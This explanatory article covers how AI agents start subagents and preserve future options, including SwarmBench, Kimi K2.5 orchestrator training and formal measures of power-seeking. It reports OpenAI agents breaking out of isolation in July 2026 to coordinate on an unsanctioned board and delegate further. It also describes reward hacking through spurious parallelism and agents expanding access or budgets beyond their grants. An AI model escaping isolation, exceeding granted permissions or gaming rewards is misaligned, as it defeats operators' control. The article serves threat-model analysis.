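# How AI systems delegate to subagents and keep their future options open, and why threat models watch for both

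## Agents, subagents and future options

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Most AI agents in use in late 2026 are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent can delegate parts of its task to other agents that it starts, called subagents. It can also act now to have more options later, for instance by saving its notes or keeping a password it may need again. Both are normal in competent work, including the work of human project managers.

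Writers on AI risk care about delegation because switching off one agent, or capping its budget, may not stop work it has already passed to others. Some also treat delegating and keeping options open, especially together, as signs that an agent considers its own power when it plans.

### The agent loop

An agent observes its situation, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. The standard vocabulary for this loop comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. For an agent repairing software, the state includes the files, the test results so far and the time left, and the agent usually sees only part of it. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. In a language model,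 the rule is implicit in the billions of numbers set by training, so nobody has to write it down.

After each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number that stands for how well things are going. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, fixes how much less a later reward counts: a reward that is $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The *value function* adds up these shrunken rewards and averages over chance, for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$:

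$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

Suppose an agent can hand in a rough answer now for a reward of 10, or work for three more steps and hand in a complete answer for a reward of 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, the complete answer is now worth 20 × 0.9³, or about 14.6, so the agent does better to keep working. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth only 2.5, so the agent does better to hand in the rough answer. The two options are worth the same when the discount factor is about 0.79.

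A state's *optimal value* is its value under the best possible policy. It depends on what the agent could do from that state, whether or not the agent ever does it. Most formal measures of future options build on this idea.

These ideas need care when applied to language models, because a model that is fixing software usually receives no rewards while it works. Its developer used rewards during training, which produced a policy. Describing the model's value function therefore means inferring from its behaviour which rewards and discount factor would explain its choices, and more than one combination will often fit. An agent that hands in the rough answer may have a discount factor of 0.5, but it would make the same choice with a discount factor of 0.9 if it valued the complete answer at only 13, which comes to about 9.5 when discounted over three steps.

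### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. A harness, or scaffold, is the program that turns it into an agent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by the research organisation METR on how hard a task AI models can complete, describes the scaffold as the part that gives the model tools and manages the interaction loop. The harness sends the model a task description and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, for example to run a command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the transcript and sends the whole transcript back. This loop repeats until the model marks the work as finished or hits a limit. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding harnesses that METR uses in its tests.

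What an agent can do depends on both the model and the harness around it. If the harness offers a command for starting new agents, the model can delegate by writing one line. Otherwise, the same model has to find another way to delegate or do the work alone.

An agent works within two limits, both measured in tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The *context window* is the amount of text the model can take in at one time. The model carries no memory from one call to the next, so its only information about earlier steps is what the harness includes in the new call. When the transcript outgrows the window, the harness has to cut or summarise the older part, though the agent can partly recover what was lost if it has written notes to a file. The *token budget* is the total amount of text the agent may process over the whole run, and the run ends when the budget is used up. An agent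 with a window of 200,000 tokens and a budget of two million tokens of new text could fill its window ten times before it had to stop.

Budgets can be measured in units other than tokens. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models direct groups of subagents, defines an execution budget that can include the number of steps or agents, the delay, or the money spent.

### How long the tasks are

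METR measures agents by their *50% time horizon*, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled human would need. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which suggests that the best models were by then near the top of what the tests could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 2026, describes the abilities that matter for AI research as rising fast and getting harder to measure.

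These numbers measure how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR notes that an agent is typically several times faster than a human on the tasks it gets right, partly because it writes code in one go and looks up less. The human in the comparison is also skilled but new to the project, and would take longer than somebody who already knows the code. A horizon doesn't cleanly separate the tasks an agent can do from those it can't. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest on some attempts but not others.

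The trend seems more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed much more. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put GPT-5's true horizon anywhere from about one hour to a little over five. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that between roughly 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early years of the trend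 somewhat less impressive, but it matters less for the rise since March 2025, which lies above that range.

METR also does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because anybody could divide them among a thousand workers. It wants a single task to consist of connected work, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes the next fault. A time horizon therefore measures how long a chain of dependent steps an agent can sustain, and is a poor guide to how much a group of agents could do in parallel.

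### Tool, subagent, copy and successor

People often confuse tools, subagents, copies and successors. Suppose an agent is repairing a software library. The test suite it runs is a tool. Another agent, which it starts to read through 400 pages of documentation and report what matters, is a subagent. Three more instances of its own model, each trying a different repair, are copies. When its budget runs out, the fresh agent that continues from its notes the next morning is a successor.

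A tool, such as the test suite, does what the agent asks and returns a result, without pursuing a goal through choices of its own. A subagent also returns a result, but it decides for itself how to get there, including which chapters to read, what to leave out and when to stop. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) draws about the same boundary. It reserves the word "delegation" for tasks above the level of a simple subroutine, and its definition includes a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. A command's name doesn't show whether it runs a tool or a subagent. Many harnesses list "start a subagent" among the agent's tools, and a search function that runs a second language model in a loop is a subagent.

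A copy is another running instance of the same model, whatever its job. Thousands of copies of a popular model may be working for different customers at any moment without delegating to one another. Subagents need not be copies. In the setup of Gao and colleagues, an orchestrator (the agent that splits up the task and combines the results) gives each subagent it creates a role, an underlying model from a pool of several, a set of tools, and a local context, which is the text the subagent starts from. A copy given a different context has different information and may act differently.

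A successor takes over a task or a goal when an earlier agent stops. It may be a copy, a different model or a newer version. Unlike a subagent, a successor has no earlier agent to check its result or correct a misunderstanding, so it depends heavily on the notes its predecessor left and inherits any errors in them. Almalki and Masud (2026), in *A Security Analysis of Long-Horizon Agentic AI Systems*, warn that false information an attacker plants in an agent's long-term memory can keep misdirecting its decisions long afterwards. A successor that trusts its predecessor's files would seem to have the same weakness.

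One running program can fit several of these descriptions. If a subagent finishes the job after the orchestrator stops running, it is also the orchestrator's successor, and it may be a copy of the orchestrator.

### Delegation that people set up, and delegation that they did not

Most delegation between agents happens because somebody built it in. The operator chooses a harness that can start subagents and decides what they may access. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) models delegation as a graph of users, agents, subagents and tools. Each link passes goals, context, authority and accountability from one party to the next. Authority has to be contained along every link, so a subagent should not end up with permissions that its creator lacked. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) turns similar ideas into rules that access-control software can enforce. For example, a person can let an agent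 pass on its authority only down a chain of fixed length, until a certain date, while some condition holds, or with the approval of several people.

Agents can also delegate when nobody has set them up to do so. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026) investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had been using an unsanctioned message board. Business Standard (2026) reported that one of them issued hundreds of assignments there, and that the agents that took these on often delegated further. According to OpenAI executives in Fortune (2026), the agents left messages by saving notes for one another as files in a repository. Agents with permission to exchange notes would do it the same way, so a reader can't tell from the file alone whether it was allowed.

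An operator may allow an agent to create subagents without allowing every task it assigns them or every password it shares with them.

### Future action capacity

An agent's *future action capacity* is the range of outcomes it can still bring about, directly or through other agents. It grows with unspent budget, working passwords, money, saved notes, knowledge of the system, and other agents that will act on a request. Deleting the only copy of a file reduces it, because the agent can no longer bring about any outcome that needed the file. The idea is informal here; researchers have proposed several ways to measure it, which do not always agree.

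A large capacity to affect outcomes may have little value to an agent. An agent with access to every machine in a company can bring about many outcomes, but if its goal is to correct one spelling mistake, nearly all of them are useless to it. Extra options cannot lower the optimal value of a state, since an optimal policy need not use them, but they may add nothing. How much they add also depends on the discount factor. An agent that counts a reward three steps away at an eighth of its value has little reason to give anything up now to have more choices later.

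Keeping capacity is different from expanding it. An agent that backs up a database before changing it, or writes notes before its context window fills, keeps what it had. An agent that starts with an ordinary user's password and obtains an administrator's, or launches ten agents that keep running after the task is done, has more than it was given. Operators generally want an agent to make the backup, but would want to be asked before it obtains the administrator's password.

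The line between keeping capacity and expanding it is less clear than these cases suggest, because it depends on the baseline. Suppose an agent will run out of tokens in an hour and arranges for more. It has only kept its capacity compared with what it can do now, but it has expanded it compared with the one-hour run its operator granted. The operator's grant seems the better baseline for safety, since under the other an agent could extend its run forever without counting as having gained anything.

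### An agent at the end of its budget

The link between delegation and future options is clearest when an agent is about to stop. If the agent with the rough answer from earlier has a discount factor of 0.9 and tokens for only one more step, it can no longer finish the complete answer itself. If only its own actions counted, its future action capacity would be almost zero and it should hand in the rough answer for 10.

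But it can spend the last step writing notes and starting a second agent with its own budget. If the second agent hands in the complete answer five steps from now, the reward of 20 is worth 20 × 0.9⁵, or about 11.8, which is more than the 10 for the rough answer. But the second agent may fail. If it succeeds only eight times in ten, the handover is worth 9.4, and the rough answer is better. The break-even success rate is about 85%. The decision to delegate therefore depends on how reliable the second agent is.

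The sum also assumes that the agent cares about what happens after it stops. If its goal is a repaired library, handing over the work can serve that goal as well as continuing would. If it pursues only reward during its own run, nothing after the last step has any value to it, so it has no reason to arrange for a successor. It is often hard to tell which description better fits a real language model, because an agent may write careful handover notes only because the instructions in its harness require it.

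## How an AI system creates and directs subagents

An orchestrator delegates by writing a description of a piece of work. The harness starts another agent with that description in its context, and the new agent's report is added to the orchestrator's transcript. Usually very little text passes in either direction, which makes long tasks manageable but also explains many failures in delegation.

### One task from start to finish

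*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, includes an example run. A user gave the model 32 videos, about 24 hours of gameplay from *Black Myth: Wukong*, and asked for a web page with a timeline of events and the moments when the player's level rose. The orchestrator listed the folder, noticed how large the files were and created 32 subagents, one for each video. Each received the path of its video, a line about what it contained and a filename for its analysis. The subagents extracted still frames, examined them, saved their analyses and sent back short summaries. The orchestrator then read the 32 analyses, chose scenes to show, started nine more subagents to cut the clips, and built the page.

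In this run the model had been advised to delegate. Its reasoning mentions a file of standing instructions that recommended parallel subagents for large videos. But models can also divide work this way unprompted. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project to turn part of mathematical physics into computer-checkable proofs. The researchers gave no hint about how to organise the work, and the orchestrator settled on launching three to five subagents at a time, each with its own set of files. It also sent some subagents to scout a proof before others attempted it.

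### The spawn action

Gao and colleagues define such a run formally in SwarmBench. For a task $x$, it consists of

$$S(x) = (o, \mathcal{H}, \Pi_o, \Pi_h, \mathcal{U}, B)$$

Here $o$ is the orchestrator, $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of subagent configurations it can choose from, and $\Pi_o$ and $\Pi_h$ are the policies of the orchestrator and the subagents. $\mathcal{U}$ contains the tools and outside environments, and $B$ is the execution budget. At each step the orchestrator observes the state $s_t$ and draws an action from $\Pi_o(\cdot \mid s_t)$. Creating a subagent, the *spawn* action, is one of the actions available, so it fits into the ordinary agent loop like any other command. It fixes four things about the new subagent:

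$$\phi_i = (r_i, m_i, \tau_i, c_i)$$

Suppose a user wants to know when twelve companies were founded, and the orchestrator creates one subagent per company. Each subagent might have the role $r_i$ of "company researcher", a cheap model $m_i$, and a search engine and a browser as its tools $\tau_i$. Its local context $c_i$ would be a paragraph naming the company and the sources to prefer.

The definition requires the subagent's tools to come from $\mathcal{U}$, the tools available to the whole run, rather than from those the orchestrator can use itself. In SwarmBench the orchestrator cannot call the task's tools, so every useful subagent can do things that the orchestrator cannot. This is harmless in a test where the researchers chose the tools, but it shows that spawning a subagent can extend what an orchestrator can bring about.

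Systems differ in what they let the orchestrator set for a subagent. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrator specifies a subgoal, a context, a set of tools and a budget for each subagent. Kimi K2.5 has one command that creates a type of subagent from a name and standing instructions, and another that gives a task to a subagent of that type. Neither command has a field for the model, the tools or the budget. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of a company's in-house system, describes a single command that takes the name of a ready-made subagent, a prompt and the files the subagent may see.

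The subagents then run, usually in parallel, while the orchestrator waits. In Kimi K2.5, each subagent returns a single message when it finishes. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* describes the same arrangement, with feedback often arriving only after dozens of steps. If the orchestrator phrased an assignment badly, it may therefore not find out until the subagent has used much of its budget on the wrong thing.

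### How well models orchestrate

SwarmBench, published in August 2026, has eight kinds of task with 50 examples each. Three mainly test how well a model splits up work: downloading the right files from simulated web pages full of near-duplicates, answering questions about large sets of documents, and solving hard mathematics problems. Another three test whether it creates suitable subagents, for example to trace the cause of a software failure through different kinds of records. The last two, writing survey articles and filling in large tables from web searches, test how well it combines results. Every orchestrator draws its subagents from the same pool of six smaller models. Part of the task is hidden from the orchestrator so that it cannot answer from its own knowledge alone.

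OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came first on six of the eight tasks and averaged 50.5 points out of 100. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was second with 43.5, and the weakest of the ten orchestrators averaged 25.2. No model did well on tracing software failures, where the best score was 10, or on a treasure hunt that needs two kinds of subagent, where it was about 10. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the scores are a better guide to which parts of orchestration are hard than to what is possible in late 2026.

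Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade the process, and it graded combining results lowest of the three skills. Running more subagents at once did not reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once on average, but Gemini 3 Flash, which ran a moderate number, saved the most time.

The contribution of delegation itself is harder to measure. The six pool models averaged between 17.9 and 24.4 when they worked alone, well below GPT-5.4 with subagents, but GPT-5.4 is also a much stronger model than any of them. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested both as an orchestrator, where it averaged 33.1, and alone, where it averaged 23.8. On the download task, however, it scored lower as an orchestrator (34.3) than alone (40.1). Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delegation, because Haiku could call on five other models when it was the orchestrator.

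A vote among the pool models is a useful comparison because it uses several models without an orchestrator to divide up the work. On the document questions, GPT-5-mini alone scored 18.2, the vote 34.9 and GPT-5.4's swarm 48.8. On the web-search tables, the scores were 6.3, 26.7 and 38.7. Voting therefore produced more than half of the swarm's improvement over GPT-5-mini on these two tasks, but it scored zero on tracing software failures.

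Gao and colleagues also turned earlier runs into notes containing workflows, practical tips and profiles of what each pool model does well, and added them to GPT-5.4's context. Its score on tracing failures rose from 10.0 to 16.4, and on survey articles from 48.2 to 54.7. Leaving out the model profiles lowered scores most, which suggests that orchestrators choose badly partly because they don't know their subagents' strengths. But the notes came from runs on the same benchmark, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with its tasks.

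### Training a model to delegate

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to delegate with a method it calls parallel-agent reinforcement learning. Training changes only the orchestrator. The subagents are fixed, earlier versions of the model, which the orchestrator learns to work with as part of its environment. The Kimi Team kept the subagents fixed because a wrong final answer does not show which agent made the mistake. The orchestrator may have split the task badly, or one of thirty subagents may have misread a page. Agents can also make mistakes even when the final answer is correct.

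The orchestrator's reward for producing solution $y$ to task $x$ has three terms:

$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x, y) = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x, y)$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures the quality of the solution, which is what the developers ultimately want. But a model with little practice delegates badly, so it scores better when it does everything itself. It then stops delegating and never gets the practice. The Kimi Team calls this *serial collapse*. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ counters it by rewarding the orchestrator for starting subagents.

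The orchestrator can earn that reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do. This is *spurious parallelism*, a case of reward hacking, in which a system earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. To discourage it, the term $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. This only partly solves the problem, since an orchestrator could presumably assign trivial subtasks that always get finished.

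For this reason the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero over the course of training. Suppose a single agent earns a performance reward of 0.8 on some task, a group earns 0.7, and the two extra terms add 0.2 for using the group. The orchestrator then gets 0.9 for delegating and 0.8 for working alone, so it learns to delegate even though the answer is worse. Once the weights reach zero, working alone earns 0.1 more. The extra terms get the model to try delegation often enough to learn how, and it then learns from the performance reward when delegating is worthwhile.

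The training tasks also push the model towards delegation. The Kimi Team wrote many tasks, such as searches across many independent sources, to be hard to finish within a single agent's step limit. The prompts never told the model to work in parallel, but parallel work tended to do better on these tasks. A model trained this way may well start subagents from habit on tasks where they help less, so a large number of subagents is weak evidence that an agent has any aim beyond its task.

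### Critical steps

The limit on steps during training counts how long the orchestrator and its subagents take together, much as a project manager counts the longest chain of jobs that have to follow one another. The Kimi Team divides a run into $T$ stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts, usually for one step, and may start a group of subagents. The stage lasts until the slowest of them finishes:

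$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i} \right)$$

If each of the twelve company lookups takes ten steps, one agent needs 120 steps to do them in sequence. An orchestrator might take five steps of its own, one of which starts all twelve subagents, for a total of 5 + 10 = 15 critical steps. The work takes an eighth of the time, although the system performs 125 steps instead of 120.

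If one company is obscure and its lookup takes 40 steps, the critical path becomes 5 + 40 = 45 steps, because the orchestrator must wait for that subagent even after the other eleven finish. A single agent would need 150 steps, so the speed-up falls from 8 times to 3.3 times. If the orchestrator could divide the slow lookup into four independent parts of ten steps each, the critical path would return to 15 steps. This gives the orchestrator a reason to find the longest part of the work and split it.

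Delegating to subagents doesn't save time when each lookup depends on the one before, because the orchestrator has to start the subagents one at a time. Twelve stages of eleven steps each take 132 steps, which is longer than doing the work alone.

Counting critical steps also doesn't penalize waste. If the orchestrator started two subagents for every company, the system would perform 245 steps, but the critical path would still be 15. A limit on critical steps controls only how long the user waits. Moonshot uses a separate reward for economical token use when training Kimi K2.5.

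### Larger swarms and other training methods

Moonshot AI has expanded the system quickly. Its announcement *Kimi K2.6* says the model, released in April 2026, can use up to 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps, up from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for K2.5 in January. At these maximums, subagents average only 13 to 15 steps each, so the largest swarms probably consist mostly of short tasks. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, the system now uses a newer model, Kimi K3, but the maximum is still 300 subagents. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), compared with about one trillion for K2.5.

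Less is public about how the American labs train models to delegate. Zhang's *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) surveyed 84 papers and systems up to May 2026. Among these, Moonshot's was the clearest public case of a company training an orchestrator. The materials on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code described how their agents work in parallel, including sixteen copies of Claude that built a C compiler together, but did not say whether the agents were trained to coordinate. OpenAI's multi-agent training drew more attention after the July 2026 incident.

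Academic groups have mostly kept the subagents fixed, as Moonshot did, and looked for better ways to tell which of the orchestrator's decisions mattered. In *E3-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) have the orchestrator propose one intermediate goal at a time and plan the subtasks for it. During training, they return to a decision, try alternatives from the same point, and compare the results. Each decision earns a reward for success, another for using fewer resources than its alternatives, and a third for producing a plan that can run.

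The success reward takes account of how little evidence a few trials provide. It is the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of an imagined decision that failed every time in the same number of trials. One success in one trial gives a reward of 0.83, while four in four give 0.996. A decision that always failed gets 0.5, because its record is identical to the imagined one's. On seven benchmarks, the trained orchestrator did modestly better than the strongest alternative, by 0.7 to 3.8 points, and was 1.16 to 1.59 times as efficient by the researchers' measure.

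*DynaFlow* (2026) starts with imitation instead. A stronger teacher model orchestrates many tasks, and the researchers keep only the runs that reach the right answer and follow the rules for delegation. The student model learns to reproduce the teacher's first move, which contains an analysis of the task and a plan for the subagents.

A group of agents can also learn to divide work without an orchestrator. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), three small models with different specialities bid for each turn, and the highest bidder acts. The group correctly answered 21% of research questions held back from training, against 9% for a single model with comparable training. No agent creates another, so this isn't delegation in the sense used so far, but such a group has no single agent at the top to inspect or switch off.

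Zhang divides orchestration into five decisions: when to start a subagent, whom to choose, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. None of the surveyed work used reinforcement learning to teach the stopping decision explicitly. Liu and colleagues' later orchestrator does decide when to finish, but it learns this only indirectly. Operators sometimes remove this decision from the agent. Under the prompt in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), an agent may run up to 15 agents at a time, or no subagents, and must keep producing results until somebody interrupts it or it reaches its usage limit.

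### Why separate contexts help

An AI system may delegate for speed, but also because each subagent has its own context window. Kimi K2.5's window holds about 256,000 tokens. If each company lookup takes 15,000 tokens of web pages and reasoning, a single agent fills its window after about sixteen companies. If a hundred subagents do the lookups and each returns a 300-token report, the orchestrator reads only 30,000 tokens, while the whole system processes 1.5 million. The orchestrator never sees the other 98%, so it depends on the subagents to pick out what matters.

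A single agent can also save space by deleting old material from its transcript. Moonshot's results allow a comparison of the two approaches on BrowseComp, a test of finding facts that are hard to locate on the web. The simple method in the table deletes the whole history whenever the transcript grows too long.

| Test | Model | One agent | One agent that clears its history | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
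| BrowseComp | Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| BrowseComp | Kimi K2.6 | – | 83.2 | 86.3 |
| WideSearch | Kimi K2.5 | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm test | Kimi K2.5 | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

A single agent can achieve most of the BrowseComp gain that the Kimi Team emphasises. K2.5's swarm raised the score from 60.6 to 78.4, but a single agent gained 14.3 of those 17.8 points by the crude method of discarding its history. Compared with that method, the swarm adds 3.5 points for K2.5 and 3.1 for K2.6. The swarm's large gain on Moonshot's own test is less surprising, since the company designed the tasks to reward parallel work. A better model also made more difference than a swarm. Less than three months later, K2.6 working alone beat K2.5's swarm on BrowseComp.

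The evidence for a speed gain is stronger. On WideSearch, a benchmark whose tasks involve compiling large tables of facts, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as one agent, and its advantage grew with the target score.

### What delegation costs

Every subagent has to read its instructions. Suppose these take 5,000 tokens and each of the twelve lookups takes another 15,000. One agent doing all twelve reads 185,000 tokens. Twelve subagents read 240,000 in total, and the orchestrator reads about 11,000 more for its own instructions, the assignments and the reports. Delegation therefore uses about 36% more new text.

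The group may still cost less in total than a single agent. The harness resends the whole transcript at every step, so a long transcript makes every later step more expensive. If each lookup takes ten equal steps, the single agent processes more than 11 million tokens, including repeats, and the group about 1.5 million. Providers often charge less for repeated text, which narrows the cost gap. A single agent that cleared its history between lookups would get most of the same saving.

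The comparison changes when subagents need the same background. If all twelve had to read a 50,000-token manual first, they would read 600,000 tokens in total, while a single agent would read 50,000. Delegation uses tokens most efficiently when the parts of a task are largely unrelated.

The cost also depends on how well the orchestrator works. Gao and colleagues measured the money spent on each run and found that on five of the eight tasks, spending more didn't necessarily bring better results. The small model Qwen3-30b often cost more than the much larger Qwen3.5-397b, and did worse. A cheap orchestrator can cost more overall if it starts work that it later has to repeat.

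### Where delegation goes wrong

The most basic failure is a lost instruction. If the user wants founding dates from official registers only and the orchestrator leaves this out of the assignments, the subagents have no way to know. Each may return a plausible date from a news site, and a short report would not reveal the problem. An instruction can also be lost at every further level of delegation. *DynaFlow* reports this kind of failure in tests of its orchestrator after the first round of training. Information was lost between agents, and the orchestrator's mistaken judgements steered the work towards wrong answers.

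Subagents that run in parallel also cannot normally see one another's work, so they may duplicate it or get in each other's way. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, two subagents that edited the same file produced conflicts that took a lot of work to repair, so the orchestrator gave each subagent different files. It then merged the changes and ran a full check of the proofs, though few tasks have such a reliable check. The prompt in *MS-Eval* (2026), a newer benchmark for delegation in office-style work, similarly advises giving three monthly summaries to three subagents, each responsible for its own document.

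According to Moonshot AI, when Kimi K2.6 coordinates a group of subagents, it can detect that one has stalled or failed and reassign its task. This makes the group more reliable, but it also means that stopping one subagent may lead the orchestrator to start another.

Subagents are sometimes unnecessary. *Building an internal agent* describes a company system that often seemed to need them, but each time the author found a simpler solution. The author built them anyway and did not find them particularly important to the existing workflows. They later proved very useful for a narrower purpose, when ordinary programs began handing single decisions to a language model and then taking back control. This is one person's experience, but it fits the BrowseComp results, where a single agent with better context management performed nearly as well as a swarm.

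## How future options are measured

Measuring an agent's future options requires deciding what counts as an option and how much each one is worth. Researchers have decided this differently. Reachability measures which states an agent can still get to, while attainable utility measures how well it could do at one goal. POWER averages attainable utility over many goals, and empowerment measures how far the agent's actions can determine where it ends up. All four can be calculated by hand for a small example.

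An agent at a start state can move to either a dead end or a hub. From the hub, it can move to any of three final states. It can never move back, and once it reaches the dead end or a final state, it stays there. Those four states each give a reward at every step the agent spends there, while the start and the hub give none. The size of each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the agent knows all four before it moves. A coding agent is in a similar position when it can either submit the one repair it has or first get access to a test server, where it could finish any of three other repairs.

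### Reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ makes distant states count for less, and the maximum selects the best policy for reaching $y$. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, each final state has a reachability of 0.9 from the hub and 0.81 from the start. With $\gamma_r = 1$, delay makes no difference, and reachability is the highest probability of ever getting to $y$.

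This formula covers one pair of states, so a measure of options has to combine many such values. Some older safety methods only checked whether the agent could return to where it started. In the example it can't return from either the hub or the dead end, so both moves look equally drastic. Krakovna and colleagues object that an agent would also get the same score for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, averages the loss over every state:

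$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\left(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\, 0\right)$$

In this formula, $s$ is the agent's current state, $s'$ is the baseline state, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. The example has six states, and the agent can reach all of them if it stays at the start. If it moves to the dead end, it can no longer reach five of them, so with no discounting the loss is 5/6. If it moves to the hub, it can no longer reach two, so the loss is 1/3. The formula doesn't count gains, and it weights useful and useless states equally.

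### Attainable utility and POWER

Attainable utility brings in a goal. It is the optimal value of a state for a given reward function $r$, which assigns a reward to each state:

$$V^*_r(s,\gamma) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's state after $t$ steps, starting from $s$. Suppose the dead end gives a reward of 0.7 per step and the three final states give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. A patient agent then has higher attainable utility at the hub than at the dead end, because from the hub it can go on to collect 0.9 per step. If the dead end gave 0.95 instead, attainable utility would be higher there. Reachability is close to a special case of attainable utility, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. It is the attainable utility for a goal that gives a one-time reward of 1 for reaching one particular state and no other reward.

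Somebody who doesn't know an agent's goal can average over many goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, do this with

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_r(s,\gamma) - r(s)\right]$$

The expectation averages over reward functions drawn from the probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that power should reflect only the ability to shape future states, so the formula subtracts $r(s)$, the reward for the state the agent is already in. The fraction at the front turns a discounted total into an average per step. Without it, the result would usually grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1.

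At the dead end, the agent collects the same reward $r$ at every step, for a discounted total of $r/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting the present reward leaves $\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying by the fraction at the front, $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, gives $r$. The average of $r$ is 1/2, so the POWER of the dead end is 1/2.

The calculation for the hub is the same, except that the agent collects the largest of three rewards. All three are below some number $x$ with probability $x^3$, so the average of the largest is

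$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^3)\,dx = \frac{3}{4}$$

With $n$ final states to choose from, POWER approaches $n/(n+1)$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At the start, where all four final states are still open, it therefore approaches 4/5.

These values depend on $\mathcal{D}$. Turner and colleagues note that if the only goal in the distribution is to be at a dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. Independent, uniform rewards conveniently treat every state alike, but there is little reason to think that the goals of real AI systems look like this. Predicting behaviour from POWER also requires further theorems about when most goals favour states with more options.

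*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) starts with a definition of power that doesn't require a distribution of goals. An agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a larger set of lotteries, meaning outcomes with given odds. But many positions can't be compared this way. If "larger" means that one set contains the other, the start ranks above both the hub and the dead end, but those two can't be ranked against each other because an agent at the hub can no longer reach the dead end. POWER can rank every pair of states only because somebody has chosen a distribution of goals.

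### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It uses no rewards at all. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, describe it as a measure of how much an agent can influence its surroundings and perceive the influence. If the agent can observe the whole state, its empowerment over $n$ steps is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I\left(A^n;\, S_{t+n} \mid s_t = s\right)$$

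In this formula $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions that the agent picks in advance, $S_{t+n}$ is the state $n$ steps later, and $p(a^n)$ gives the probability of each sequence. The *mutual information* $I$ is the uncertainty about the later state minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A), \qquad H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$$

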